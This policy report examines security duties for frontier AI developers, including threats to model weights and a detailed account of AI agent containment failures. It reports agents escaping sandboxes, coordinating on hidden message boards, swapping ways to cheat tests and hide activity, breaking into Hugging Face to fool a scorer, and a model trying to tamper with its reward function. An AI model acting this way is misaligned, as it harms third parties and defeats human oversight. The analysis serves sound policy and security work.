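# Security obligations for frontier AI developers before a major incident

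## What frontier AI developers have to protect, and from whom

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Security obligations are these companies' duties to guard their models, and the knowledge behind them, against theft, tampering and escape. Some of these duties are already law, while others are voluntary promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, notes that some developers have made no public security commitments. Much of the current debate concerns advance rules, which are binding duties that apply before any harm has occurred.

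*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), used "frontier" for models that match or exceed the most capable ones at the time of their development, so a model can leave the frontier without changing. The law needs a firmer definition, so each law sets its own threshold, which is the amount of training compute (the calculations that go into training a model), revenue or capability at which a duty begins to apply. Anthropic's policy proposal, *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), included a test of spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It added that a capability threshold might make sense later, since the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

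### Four things to secure

A language model consists mostly of numbers. Training software repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's output, and the final values are called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model.

RAND concentrated on weights because one set of files holds the product of very expensive training. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, puts the cost of frontier training in the hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief avoids that cost and, by RAND's account, needs only two things besides the weights. One is the computing power to run the model, which RAND said in 2024 cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The other is the model's architecture, the structure the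 weights fit into, which a thief might be able to work out from the weights themselves.

Nobody can recall a copied set of weights. The developer still has the original, but the copy runs on machines where the developer cannot log its use or shut it down. Filters that screen users' questions and the model's answers stay behind on the developer's servers. Other safeguards are built into the weights, but *AI Security Priorities* warns that a thief could remove them and redistribute the unrestricted model at scale. RAND knew of at least one leading model that had already leaked beyond recall, and possibly a second, citing press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

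Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of protected data out of the systems meant to hold it. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, and RAND argued that this size makes exfiltration easier to notice or prevent.

Algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that make models better, offer no such help. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND researchers Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found them spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and listed 44 ways an attacker might get at them. A few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at somebody's screen can reveal one. For example, an intruder reportedly got into an online forum in early 2023 where OpenAI staff discussed the company's technology, and took details of how its AI systems were designed, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets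 in 2023 data breach* (2024). Training data and the algorithms themselves apparently stayed safe.

An attacker may also prefer to alter a model rather than steal it. Integrity is the assurance that nobody has secretly altered a model, its data or its code. Tampering can be worse for the developer than theft, because the developer keeps trusting a compromised system. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, described covert sabotage that starts small, degrades a model's performance and uses up the developer's resources before anyone works out why. The saboteur could also be an AI model. In a study summarised in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises in which cheating could earn a reward. In later simulations, the model tried to tamper with its own reward function,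 the code that scores its work in training. No real system changed, because another model simulated the results of its actions, but the experiment illustrates how an integrity failure could start inside the company.

Containment means keeping a model under test inside the computers and networks assigned to it. Developers need it when they test how dangerous a new model could be, because they set the model tasks such as breaking into a mock network, often with its usual safeguards reduced. In July 2026, containment failed and OpenAI agents under test got out. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reported that the agents ran code on 41 production servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

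### Where the danger comes from

Criminals are the most familiar attackers, and they want something to sell or hold for ransom. A small group can now do more than its size would suggest. In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* described how three researchers in India, from the small firm Hacktron, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude. They reached OpenAI's private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). The three were testing security and meant no harm, but criminals could presumably try the same thing.

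Insiders have an advantage over outside attackers because the company has already given them access. Thiergart cited an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design. Contractors count as insiders too. A few workers at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model, and used it outside their assigned work. One of the models they reached was Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable, but they did not take any model weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks and that Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of finding out.

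Competitors can copy a good deal from a model without breaking in. In distillation, a company collects a rival model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them. The NSA, CISA and the FBI have accused China-based companies of doing this to American frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Their warning covers six companies, and the targets included Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Google regards the practice as theft of intellectual property through legitimate access routes (Mitchell, 2026, *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse*). Because distillation doesn't involve taking the weights, a rule about guarding them would do little to stop it. Anyone drafting a security rule has to decide whether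 it covers distillation.

States have the most money and patience, and they can combine hacking with spies and recruited employees. RAND grades the protection of model weights in five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each matched to a stronger class of attacker. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3, which is enough to stop criminal syndicates but well short of what is needed to stop a capable state. Anthropic disputes the assessments, objecting that RAND made them without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). This is a fair criticism of the method, but it does little to weaken the finding, because Anthropic's own August risk report had already excluded state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws from the scope of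 its safeguards. Anthropic said there that no frontier developer meets the standard of protecting against such attackers.

The developer's own models are the newest threat on the list. Thiergart argued that companies should treat them as a novel kind of insider threat, because they work inside the network at great speed and nobody has much experience of what they might do there. Besides ordinary theft, Anthropic now names the danger that its models might hack their way out of its systems and the danger that somebody might misuse a model to attack Anthropic from outside. Models can be a threat without malice. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet connection, but an outside evaluator's test environment had one that should have been closed.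 Anthropic's preliminary view is that the incidents came partly from a careless set-up and partly from recklessness in the models, which pursued a narrow task without enough regard for what they might damage.

These threats overlap. A state can bribe an insider or back a competitor. A developer that plans only for hackers breaking in from outside remains vulnerable to several other kinds of attack.

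### Warning incidents and major incidents

Here, a major incident means a theft, tampering or loss of containment that leads to large-scale harm, and a warning incident means a serious security failure that does not lead to such harm. Laws and bills use the term "critical safety incident" for an event that a frontier developer must report, but their definitions differ. Anthropic's proposal, for example, would include both the unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights and their deliberate, malicious modification.

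As of December 2026, there have been warning incidents, including the contractors' misuse of Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face attack, but no known case has led to harm on the scale of a major incident. California is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, as YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reported.

There is also no public confirmation that any state has stolen a frontier model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights by anyone as of December 2025, so it evidently does not count the Meta and Mistral leaks as thefts. Nothing since then has clearly changed that. The US agencies' accusation in September 2026 concerned distillation. In December, Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* relayed the Financial Times' findings about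 how exposed the two companies are, which describe a weakness but no theft.

This may offer little comfort, because a skilled spy can copy a model without removing the original or revealing the theft. Companies may not disclose break-ins either. The 2023 break-in at OpenAI became public only in 2024, when the press reported it. Under the definitions, if a state stole a frontier model and only studied it, the theft would be a warning incident. It would become a major incident if the model helped to do great damage years later, when no security rule could undo the copying.

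### Security duties and release rules

A security duty governs how a developer protects a model for as long as the model exists, including the months before anyone outside the company has heard of it. It is separate from a release rule, which governs whether, and to whom, the developer may offer the model. Public argument about dangerous AI often focuses on release.

Release rules don't cover models that a company keeps for internal use, but a thief would still want them, perhaps more than the models on sale. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained a stronger model, "Model 2", and did not plan to release it. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions for internal use (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

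Release decisions are also separate from weight security when a single model reaches different users in different forms. Anthropic's (2026) system card, the technical document describing Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, presents the two as configurations of one new model. Fable 5 has safeguards against cyber misuse, while Mythos 5 runs without them for selected partners. Deciding who gets which configuration is a release decision and does not protect the underlying weights. A thief who copied the weights would have no reason to follow Anthropic's rules about who can use the model without safeguards.

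Publishing a model's weights for anyone to download ends the developer's duty to secure them, since, as RAND pointed out, there is no longer any value in securing particular copies. The developer should therefore consider whether a model is too dangerous to publish before releasing its weights. A security duty protects that choice by preventing a thief from publishing them first.

A developer could in principle satisfy a strict security duty and still sell access to all its customers, but tighter security would have other drawbacks. Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House's National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect themselves, told the Financial Times that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting what employees can see. Mehta notes that such measures could slow model development.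 Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, still thinks the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

A security requirement can take several forms. A prescriptive rule specifies the controls a company must install, such as blocking outbound traffic from computing clusters by default. An outcome-based rule specifies a result, such as preventing a criminal syndicate from copying the weights, and lets the company decide how to achieve it. What a risk-informed rule requires depends on an assessment of the company's own risks, so two developers may have to adopt different protections.

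Lawmakers can mix these forms. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) sketched a government-enforced system for high-risk AI developers that combines prescriptive, outcome-based and risk-informed requirements. To make companies comply, somebody needs the authority to issue the requirements, inspectors or auditors have to check whether companies follow them, and companies that ignore them have to face penalties. Authority, requirements, checks and penalties together make up a compliance regime. Mitch and colleagues examined seven such regimes in American industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found more frequent security gaps where any of these elements was weak.

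## Known security incidents at frontier AI developers

The best-documented security failure at a frontier developer began in the spring of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI found ways around the limits of their test environment. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own, using tools such as a command line. The failure ended in July with the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI, Hugging Face and two outside research groups have published accounts of it, so readers can trace who knew what and when, sometimes to the minute. The public record on most other known cases is much shorter.

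### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

OpenAI trains and tests many of its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should keep them off the internet. Agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from Artifactory, a package store that it ran on its own network. Agents wrote the first stray file there on April 20, according to the event table in OpenAI's technical report. On May 8, an agent with a task it could not finish offline tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed. On May 12, another agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes and began writing their own, using Artifactory as a message board.

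By May 26, agents had used the store to get onto the internet. That same day, some agents in an unrelated training workload, which did have limited web access, used credentials that Hugging Face's customers had left exposed online and created a repository on its site. This happened more than six weeks before the July attack, and OpenAI has found no link between the two. Around May 26, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and agents going online when they shouldn't have.

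The next warning came on June 27, a day after agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They saw that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The activity continued for another week, until its volume brought Artifactory down late on July 4.

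OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5. Investigators found an unauthorised administrator account, took the system offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Rebuilding Artifactory also wiped the message board, more or less by accident. The leaders in charge of the response did not know about the board or understand what it meant, even though the on-call responders had identified it eight days earlier. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on July 8.

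They soon had a new message board as well. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents used it between July 7 and July 13, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents got into Hugging Face's production systems on July 11. They ran code on the 41 servers, collected credentials and copied four private code repositories. They went from one machine to administrator-level control over several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

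METR and Redwood found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that their cheating would pass, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The agents could already produce the test's answers by cheating, though OpenAI (2026) had first described them as going to extreme lengths to find the solutions. Deceiving the scorer would not have raised their scores, because OpenAI's own version of it didn't check how an agent had found its answer.

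Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses language models to sort real alarms from noise. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, dates the end of the intrusion to July 13, when Hugging Face cut off access. Hugging Face made the attack public on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had recorded more than 17,000 events and informed law enforcement, but it did not know which model powered the agents. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected its own data.

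OpenAI's own alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, when its monitoring tool detected unusual activity around access credentials. Agents were by then attacking OpenAI's research infrastructure, and the alert did not concern Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind, and the two companies shared their findings. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21.

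So OpenAI detected the attack on itself but not the one on Hugging Face, and evidence from Hugging Face helped it connect the two. The dates in these accounts give the following delays.

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| First message-board note (May 12) | Alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests (July 19) | 68 |
| OpenAI team notices the board and the internet access (about May 26) | Same alert (July 19) | about 54 |
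| On-call staff let the test continue (June 27) | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems (July 11) | 14 |
| OpenAI opens a security incident (July 5) | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems (July 11) | 6 |
| Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems (July 11) | Hugging Face cuts them off (July 13) | 2 |
| Hugging Face cuts them off (July 13) | Hugging Face tells the public (July 16) | 3 |
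| Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems (July 11) | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack (July 20) | 9 |
| OpenAI makes the connection (July 20) | OpenAI tells the public (July 21) | 1 |
| On-call staff let the test continue (June 27) | OpenAI publishes its full report (August 26) | 60 |

The long delays came between someone at OpenAI noticing something and the company acting on it. Better monitoring would have helped to some extent. OpenAI already had monitors that read an agent's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate deserves some caution, since OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight from this incident. It also doesn't address June 27,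 when an alert went off and people investigated, but the test continued. OpenAI seems to have lacked a rule about who had to be told of such a finding and when a test had to stop. It lists weak escalation among the causes. OpenAI concedes in its blog post that early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while the technical report from the same day uses "could have".

By the usual standards of corporate disclosure, one day between making the connection and admitting it is fast, but OpenAI disclosed other details in stages. The July 21 post called the test environment "highly isolated" and did not mention the warnings of May and June. On July 24 OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, as Fortune (2026) reported. On July 28 it added that the agents had used four accounts on four other online services, and that what it had first called a "pre-release model" was an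 internal prototype it had never meant to release. A day later, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) still listed as unknown when OpenAI had realised its own models were responsible.

The August 26 report revealed the decision to let the test continue, which became the basis for Axios' headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI still left out the instructions it had given the agents, as Forlini pointed out, and it had limited what METR and Redwood could examine. Even so, outsiders know far more about this incident than about any other on record, mostly because OpenAI chose to publish.

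### Other models acting on outside systems

Within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed its three incidents involving Claude models, and Meta disclosed that its models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. Hugging Face was an unusually capable victim, with its own security team and AI-assisted monitoring. An organisation without them might take much longer to notice an intrusion by another organisation's model, or might never notice it.

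From May 2026, OpenAI agents used DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, as another message board. They swapped ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. Reuters broke the story on September 4, in an article available as CP24's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), and put the number of edits at more than 15,000. Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026), an AFP report, gives a figure of about 18,000 messages. No private data seems to have been involved, but the episode was a containment failure that went on for months on a public website.

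A moderator began deleting the agents' pages in June, and the agents responded by making backups. In late August, a group of researchers, including Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, found the site while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity. They had to work out whose agents these were. About half the accounts had names suggesting a link to OpenAI, and server logs showed that much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. The logs also showed repeated visits by OpenAI employees after the episode.

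Those visits fit the account of two people familiar with the matter, who told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had disclosed relevant incidents, and that the German activity did not belong in the report on the Hugging Face incident because the two were unrelated. The second point is reasonable as far as it goes, but the omission left readers of a 37-page report on escaped agents, published on August 26, with no way of knowing that another group of the company's agents had been active on a German wiki for part of the spring.

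OpenAI confirmed the incident the day after the Reuters story and promised a framework for disclosing such events, according to Constantin's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026). By September 7, the European Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI and was investigating, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Counting from the end of May, the public waited at least 96 days to learn of the incident.

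### Intruders, insiders, leaks and suppliers

The remaining known incidents are more familiar kinds of security failure. Outside intruders have got into OpenAI at least twice, in the forum break-in of 2023 and the Hacktron test of 2026. The Hacktron team wanted to demonstrate a weakness, so it had good reason to talk about the test. The forum intruder had no such reason to talk about the break-in, and OpenAI seems to have had none either, leaving the press to make it public.

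The best-known insider case is that of Linwei Ding, the Google engineer who took the chip-design documents. It became public in March 2024 because US prosecutors charged him. A prosecution puts on record facts that a company would usually keep to itself, such as which files the person copied and over what period. But prosecutors can charge only someone whom the employer or an investigator has caught, and a company that wants to avoid a trial can dismiss the employee without reporting the theft.

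Leaked weights are the easiest kind of incident to discover, at least when the leaker wants others to have them, because nobody needs to investigate whether the weights got out. Meta had shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and in March 2023 a copy appeared online for anyone to download. The Mistral model surfaced in much the same way.

Suppliers can create security risks through the people they provide, like the data-labelling contractors who got hold of a key to Anthropic's models, or through what they store for other companies, since a break-in at the supplier puts its customers at risk. *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked* (Gülen, 2024) describes such a break-in two years before the OpenAI incident. Intruders got into Spaces, the part of Hugging Face where users build and share AI apps, and may have taken the secrets that those apps use to log in to other services. Hugging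 Face announced this within a week of detecting it and informed law enforcement and data protection agencies. Hugging Face isn't a frontier developer, so the case is strictly outside the subject, but frontier developers' models and test data pass through companies like it.

The table sets out the main cases. A dash means that it is not established who first noticed.

| Type | Case | Date | What they reached | Who found it | How it became public |
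|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | April–July 2026 | Production servers, credentials and private code at Hugging Face; OpenAI's own research systems | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | The victim's disclosure, then OpenAI's admission |
| Containment | OpenAI agents and DseWiki | From May 2026 | A public wiki | OpenAI and, separately, outside researchers | The researchers' report and Reuters |
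| Containment | Anthropic models under test | Disclosed July 2026 | Systems of three outside organisations | — | Anthropic's disclosure |
| Containment | Meta models under test | Disclosed in summer 2026 | Real systems outside the company | — | Meta's disclosure |
| Outside intrusion | OpenAI staff forum | Early 2023 | Details of how AI systems were designed | — | Press reports in 2024 |
| Outside intrusion | Hacktron and OpenAI | 2026 | Private code | The intruders, who were testing security | Press reports |
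| Insider theft | Linwei Ding at Google | Charged March 2024 | More than 500 documents on chip design | Google | Criminal charges |
| Leaked weights | Meta's LLaMA | March 2023 | Model weights | Anyone who saw the download | The leak itself |
| Leaked weights (possible) | Mistral model | January 2024 | Model weights | Anyone who saw the download | The leak itself |
| Supplier | Anthropic's data-labelling contractors | 2026 | Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, but no weights | — | Press reports |
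| Supplier | Hugging Face Spaces | 2024 | Possibly users' login secrets | Hugging Face | Hugging Face's disclosure |

### Why the cases give no rate

The table doesn't show how often frontier developers suffer security failures or which developer is worst. Nearly every entry is there because a company, a victim, a prosecutor or a reporter chose to disclose the incident. The law did little to force these disclosures. Mission Local reported, for example, that California officials concluded the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold for a report under the state's AI safety law.

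The number of known incidents equals the true number multiplied by the share that are detected and the share of those that become public. If half of all incidents are detected and a fifth of those become public, ten known incidents would imply a hundred real ones. If both shares were 90%, ten known incidents would imply about twelve. Nobody knows either share, and calculating an incident rate would also require a denominator, such as the number of tests developers run, which they do not publish.

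Comparing companies is just as risky. If one developer has ten incidents and discloses eight, while another has forty and discloses four, the public record will make the first look twice as bad even though the second had four times as many. OpenAI takes up more of the table than any other developer. Its security may have been worse, but it also published a long report, attracted more reporters than its rivals and had agents that left thousands of messages on a public website. No containment case in the table involves Google, xAI or a Chinese developer, but that is only weak evidence that they have had none.

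The timing of the cases has the same problem. Most of the containment failures came to light between July and September 2026. Some of that cluster may well be real, since more capable agents probably escape more often. But Anthropic and Meta came forward just after the Hugging Face attack had drawn attention to the subject, and Von Arx's group found the wiki because it had gone looking, so increased attention alone could explain the jump. The count for the most recent months is probably too low. The wiki took three months to surface, and the forum break-in took more than a year. If other cases take as long, some incidents from the autumn of 2026 will not be public until 2027.

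In both of the well-documented OpenAI cases, people outside the company seem to have reacted to the agents before OpenAI understood what was going on. Hugging Face's security team did so in one case, and the wiki's moderator did in the other. This pattern may come from the way the cases reached the public, because an incident that outsiders notice is far more likely to become public than one that the developer catches and fixes on its own. Developers may catch most of their incidents early, and the public would hear about few of them.

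Incidents can also be misclassified. As of July 20, OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database, described an attack by an autonomous agent but named no developer. A researcher counting cases that day would have classified it as an outside attack on a hosting company. A day later, it was known to be a containment failure at OpenAI. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server, so OpenAI's role would probably have emerged eventually. If the attacker had left fewer traces or Hugging Face had investigated less thoroughly, the case might still be misclassified.

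According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the EU's AI Office, which enforces the bloc's AI Act, knew of another OpenAI security incident, called "RubyGems", but had received no formal report of it from the company. In October, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relayed a Euronews report that the office had asked both companies for information about the summer's incidents after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were not enough.

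The known cases are still useful to somebody writing a rule. They establish a minimum for how much has gone wrong. One well-documented escape is also enough to refute the claim that a sandbox will reliably hold a capable model, even if many other sandboxes have held. A detailed account of a single failure can also show which step failed, which a count of incidents might not. In OpenAI's case, for example, the June 27 alert reached people who understood what the agents were doing, but the test continued.

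## The case for and against setting rules before a breach

The record of security failures is patchy, so lawmakers can either impose binding duties on frontier developers now or wait for more evidence. California faced this choice in 2024 with the bill SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, partly for lack of evidence. The incidents of summer 2026 reopened the debate.

### Why developers may spend too little on security

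A developer that loses control of its model bears only part of the damage. It may lose customers, face lawsuits and lose ground to a rival. But if a thief uses the model to attack hospitals or design a pathogen, most of the victims will be people who never dealt with the company. Economists call such harms to outsiders externalities. A company that counts only its own losses stops spending on security once another dollar would save it less than a dollar, even if that dollar would save everyone else a hundred. Mitch and colleagues found this reasoning behind American security rules for chemical plants and nuclear reactors, where a breach could hurt the neighbours far more than the owner.

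Competition makes the shortfall worse. Tight security slows research, so a developer that accepts the delay while its rivals don't may lose its lead. Each company then has a reason to skimp on security because it expects the others to. Mitch and colleagues warn of such a "race to the bottom" and cite former employees who described lax security at their companies. That evidence is limited because they interviewed few current employees of AI developers. If the race is real, though, a binding rule would help the careful companies by holding their rivals to the same standard, provided that someone checks compliance.

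One argument against setting rules before a breach is that they are unnecessary, because developers' businesses depend on their model weights and they already have strong reasons to protect them. These companies can afford good security engineers, and several have published frameworks promising stronger protection as their models become more capable.

The thieves who would hurt a developer most aren't necessarily the ones who would hurt the public most. A rival that copies a model and undersells its developer does great damage to the developer but very little to the public. If a state quietly copied the same model to help its hackers, the developer might never lose a customer. Self-interest should therefore lead developers to protect their models decently against commercial thieves and criminals, but less well against states. The disputed assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026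 found roughly this pattern. They don't prove that self-interest explains it, because states are also much harder to stop, and a company with perfect incentives might still fail to keep them out.

### Why the timing matters

Underinvestment in security is a reason to have a rule at some point, but not necessarily before the first disaster. A government could instead let companies make their own choices and then make them pay for any harm. This works fairly well for many products. It works badly for stolen weights, because nobody can get them back and a company can't pay more in damages than it owns. Once the damages exceed what it owns, a worse disaster costs the company nothing extra, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no further reason to be careful.

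Strong security also takes years to build, so a rule adopted the week after a theft would be too late to protect the stolen model and would do little to protect the next one.

Governments that act in a hurry also tend to use whatever powers they already have. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. This wasn't a response to a theft, so it is only indirect evidence of how a government would react to one. Still, officials who can't carry out inspections, order corrections or impose fines may find that a shutdown is their only strong option.

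A disaster may also fail to produce a rule at all. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes the Morris worm, a program that a Cornell graduate student released in 1988 to count the machines on the internet. It spread out of control and compromised between 5% and 10% of them within a day. Researchers had already been writing about weak computer security for years. The government prosecuted the student, who received probation, a fine and community service, but the underlying weaknesses remained and were much harder to fix once the internet was a commercial network with many owners.

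One case can't establish a general law about disasters, and an early security mandate might have slowed the internet's growth. Mitch and colleagues describe other industries, such as electricity and payment cards, where repeated failures led to common security standards. But those industries could survive those failures while they learned. Anyone who plans to wait for a major AI incident is assuming that the first one will be survivable and that lawmakers will draw the right lesson from it.

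### What a rule is worth when nobody knows the odds

If the two sides disagree about whether a rule is worthwhile, they need to disagree about at least one of four quantities: the rule's yearly cost to a developer (c), the yearly chance that somebody steals the developer's model without the rule (p), the fraction by which the rule cuts that chance (r), and the harm a theft would cause (H). On average, the rule prevents r × p × H of harm a year, so it is worthwhile if r × p × H is greater than c.

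The numbers that follow are illustrative. Let c be $500 million, r be one half and H be $100 billion. The rule then breaks even when p is 1%. Now suppose experts can say only that p is between 0.1% and 10%, a hundredfold range.

| Yearly chance of the harm (p) | Average harm prevented a year | Cost a year | Net benefit a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $50 million | $500 million | –$450 million |
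| 1% | $500 million | $500 million | 0 |
| 10% | $5 billion | $500 million | $4.5 billion |

The rule roughly breaks even in the middle row, but uncertainty about p favours it here because the possible gain is ten times the possible loss. If the three values of p are equally likely, their average is 3.7%, and the rule prevents an expected $1.85 billion of harm a year for $500 million.

The rule would not be worth its cost if the whole range were ten times lower. With p between 0.01% and 1%, the average would be 0.37% and the rule would prevent only $185 million a year in expected losses. So a sceptic needs to argue that the risk is low, not just that it is uncertain. Even with the original range, the rule would prevent only $185 million a year if it produced mostly paperwork and cut the risk by 5% instead of half. There isn't much evidence about r, the amount by which a rule would cut the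 risk, either. Mitch and colleagues couldn't say which of the seven American regimes they examined gave the best security, because there is so little public data on how well the regulated companies perform.

The same numbers show how a developer could underinvest in security. If the developer would bear $5 billion of the $100 billion, the extra security would save it only $250 million a year even if p were 10%, half of what the security costs. A company acting for its shareholders would not buy it, although society as a whole would gain a net $4.5 billion.

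Another option is to wait a year and learn more before setting a rule. Suppose a year of research would show whether p is above or below 1%, narrowing its range from a factor of 100 to a factor of ten. The next table compares the choices over ten years, ignoring interest and assuming that protection begins as soon as the rule does.

| Choice | Average net benefit over ten years |
|---|---|
| Adopt now, and repeal after a year if p proves to be low | $14.85 billion |
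| Adopt now, with no way to repeal | $13.5 billion |
| Wait a year, learn which half of the range is right, then decide | $13.5 billion |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then adopt | $12.15 billion |

Waiting does as well as an irreversible rule because the nine years of wasted spending it avoids if the risk turns out to be low offset the one year it leaves unprotected. Over a period longer than ten years, waiting would do better than the irreversible rule. A rule that lawmakers can repeal does better than waiting, since they can collect the same evidence while the protection is in place. Real rules are only partly reversible. If one is repealed, a company can stop filing reports at once, but it can't get back the money it spent rebuilding a data centre.

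The calculation also treats p as constant. If strong protection takes three years to build, delaying by a year leaves developers without it in the fourth year from now, when models will probably be more dangerous than today's. Waiting is worst when nobody learns anything during the year, so it matters where the evidence would come from.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

On September 24, 2024, five days before Newsom's veto, seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They argued that evidence of risk should meet a high standard before lawmakers adopt "highly committal" policy, and warned that a law that misjudges the risk could do more harm than good. They still wanted lawmakers to act. They called for more transparency and asked researchers to study what developers should report, including model theft. They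 also wanted a blueprint that would match possible future conditions, such as a particular dangerous capability, with policy responses.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) objects that requiring strong evidence before regulating can prevent that evidence from ever emerging, because companies decide what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. The paper also found the 2024 article's milestones too vague for anyone to tell when researchers had met them. This is a serious problem for any policy of waiting, because people can keep demanding more evidence indefinitely if nobody has specified how much is enough.

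Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they go about it. They accept that poor evidence can be a reason to delay substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process regulation, because lawmakers would learn about the risk through documents, risk assessments and incident reports. They list 15 process measures, including one that would require developers to describe their security in general terms that don't help an attacker.

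Calls for more evidence have been compared to the delaying tactics of tobacco and oil companies. The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but a request for evidence can be reasonable even when it serves an industry's interests.

By June 2025 the two camps had moved closer together. Newsom had commissioned the California report in the month of the veto, and several researchers who had signed the 2024 article worked on it, including the article's lead author. In the report, Bommasani and colleagues counted simulations, historical comparisons and well-founded predictions as evidence, alongside past harms. They pointed out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. They took no position on any particular bill but favoured public transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful events.

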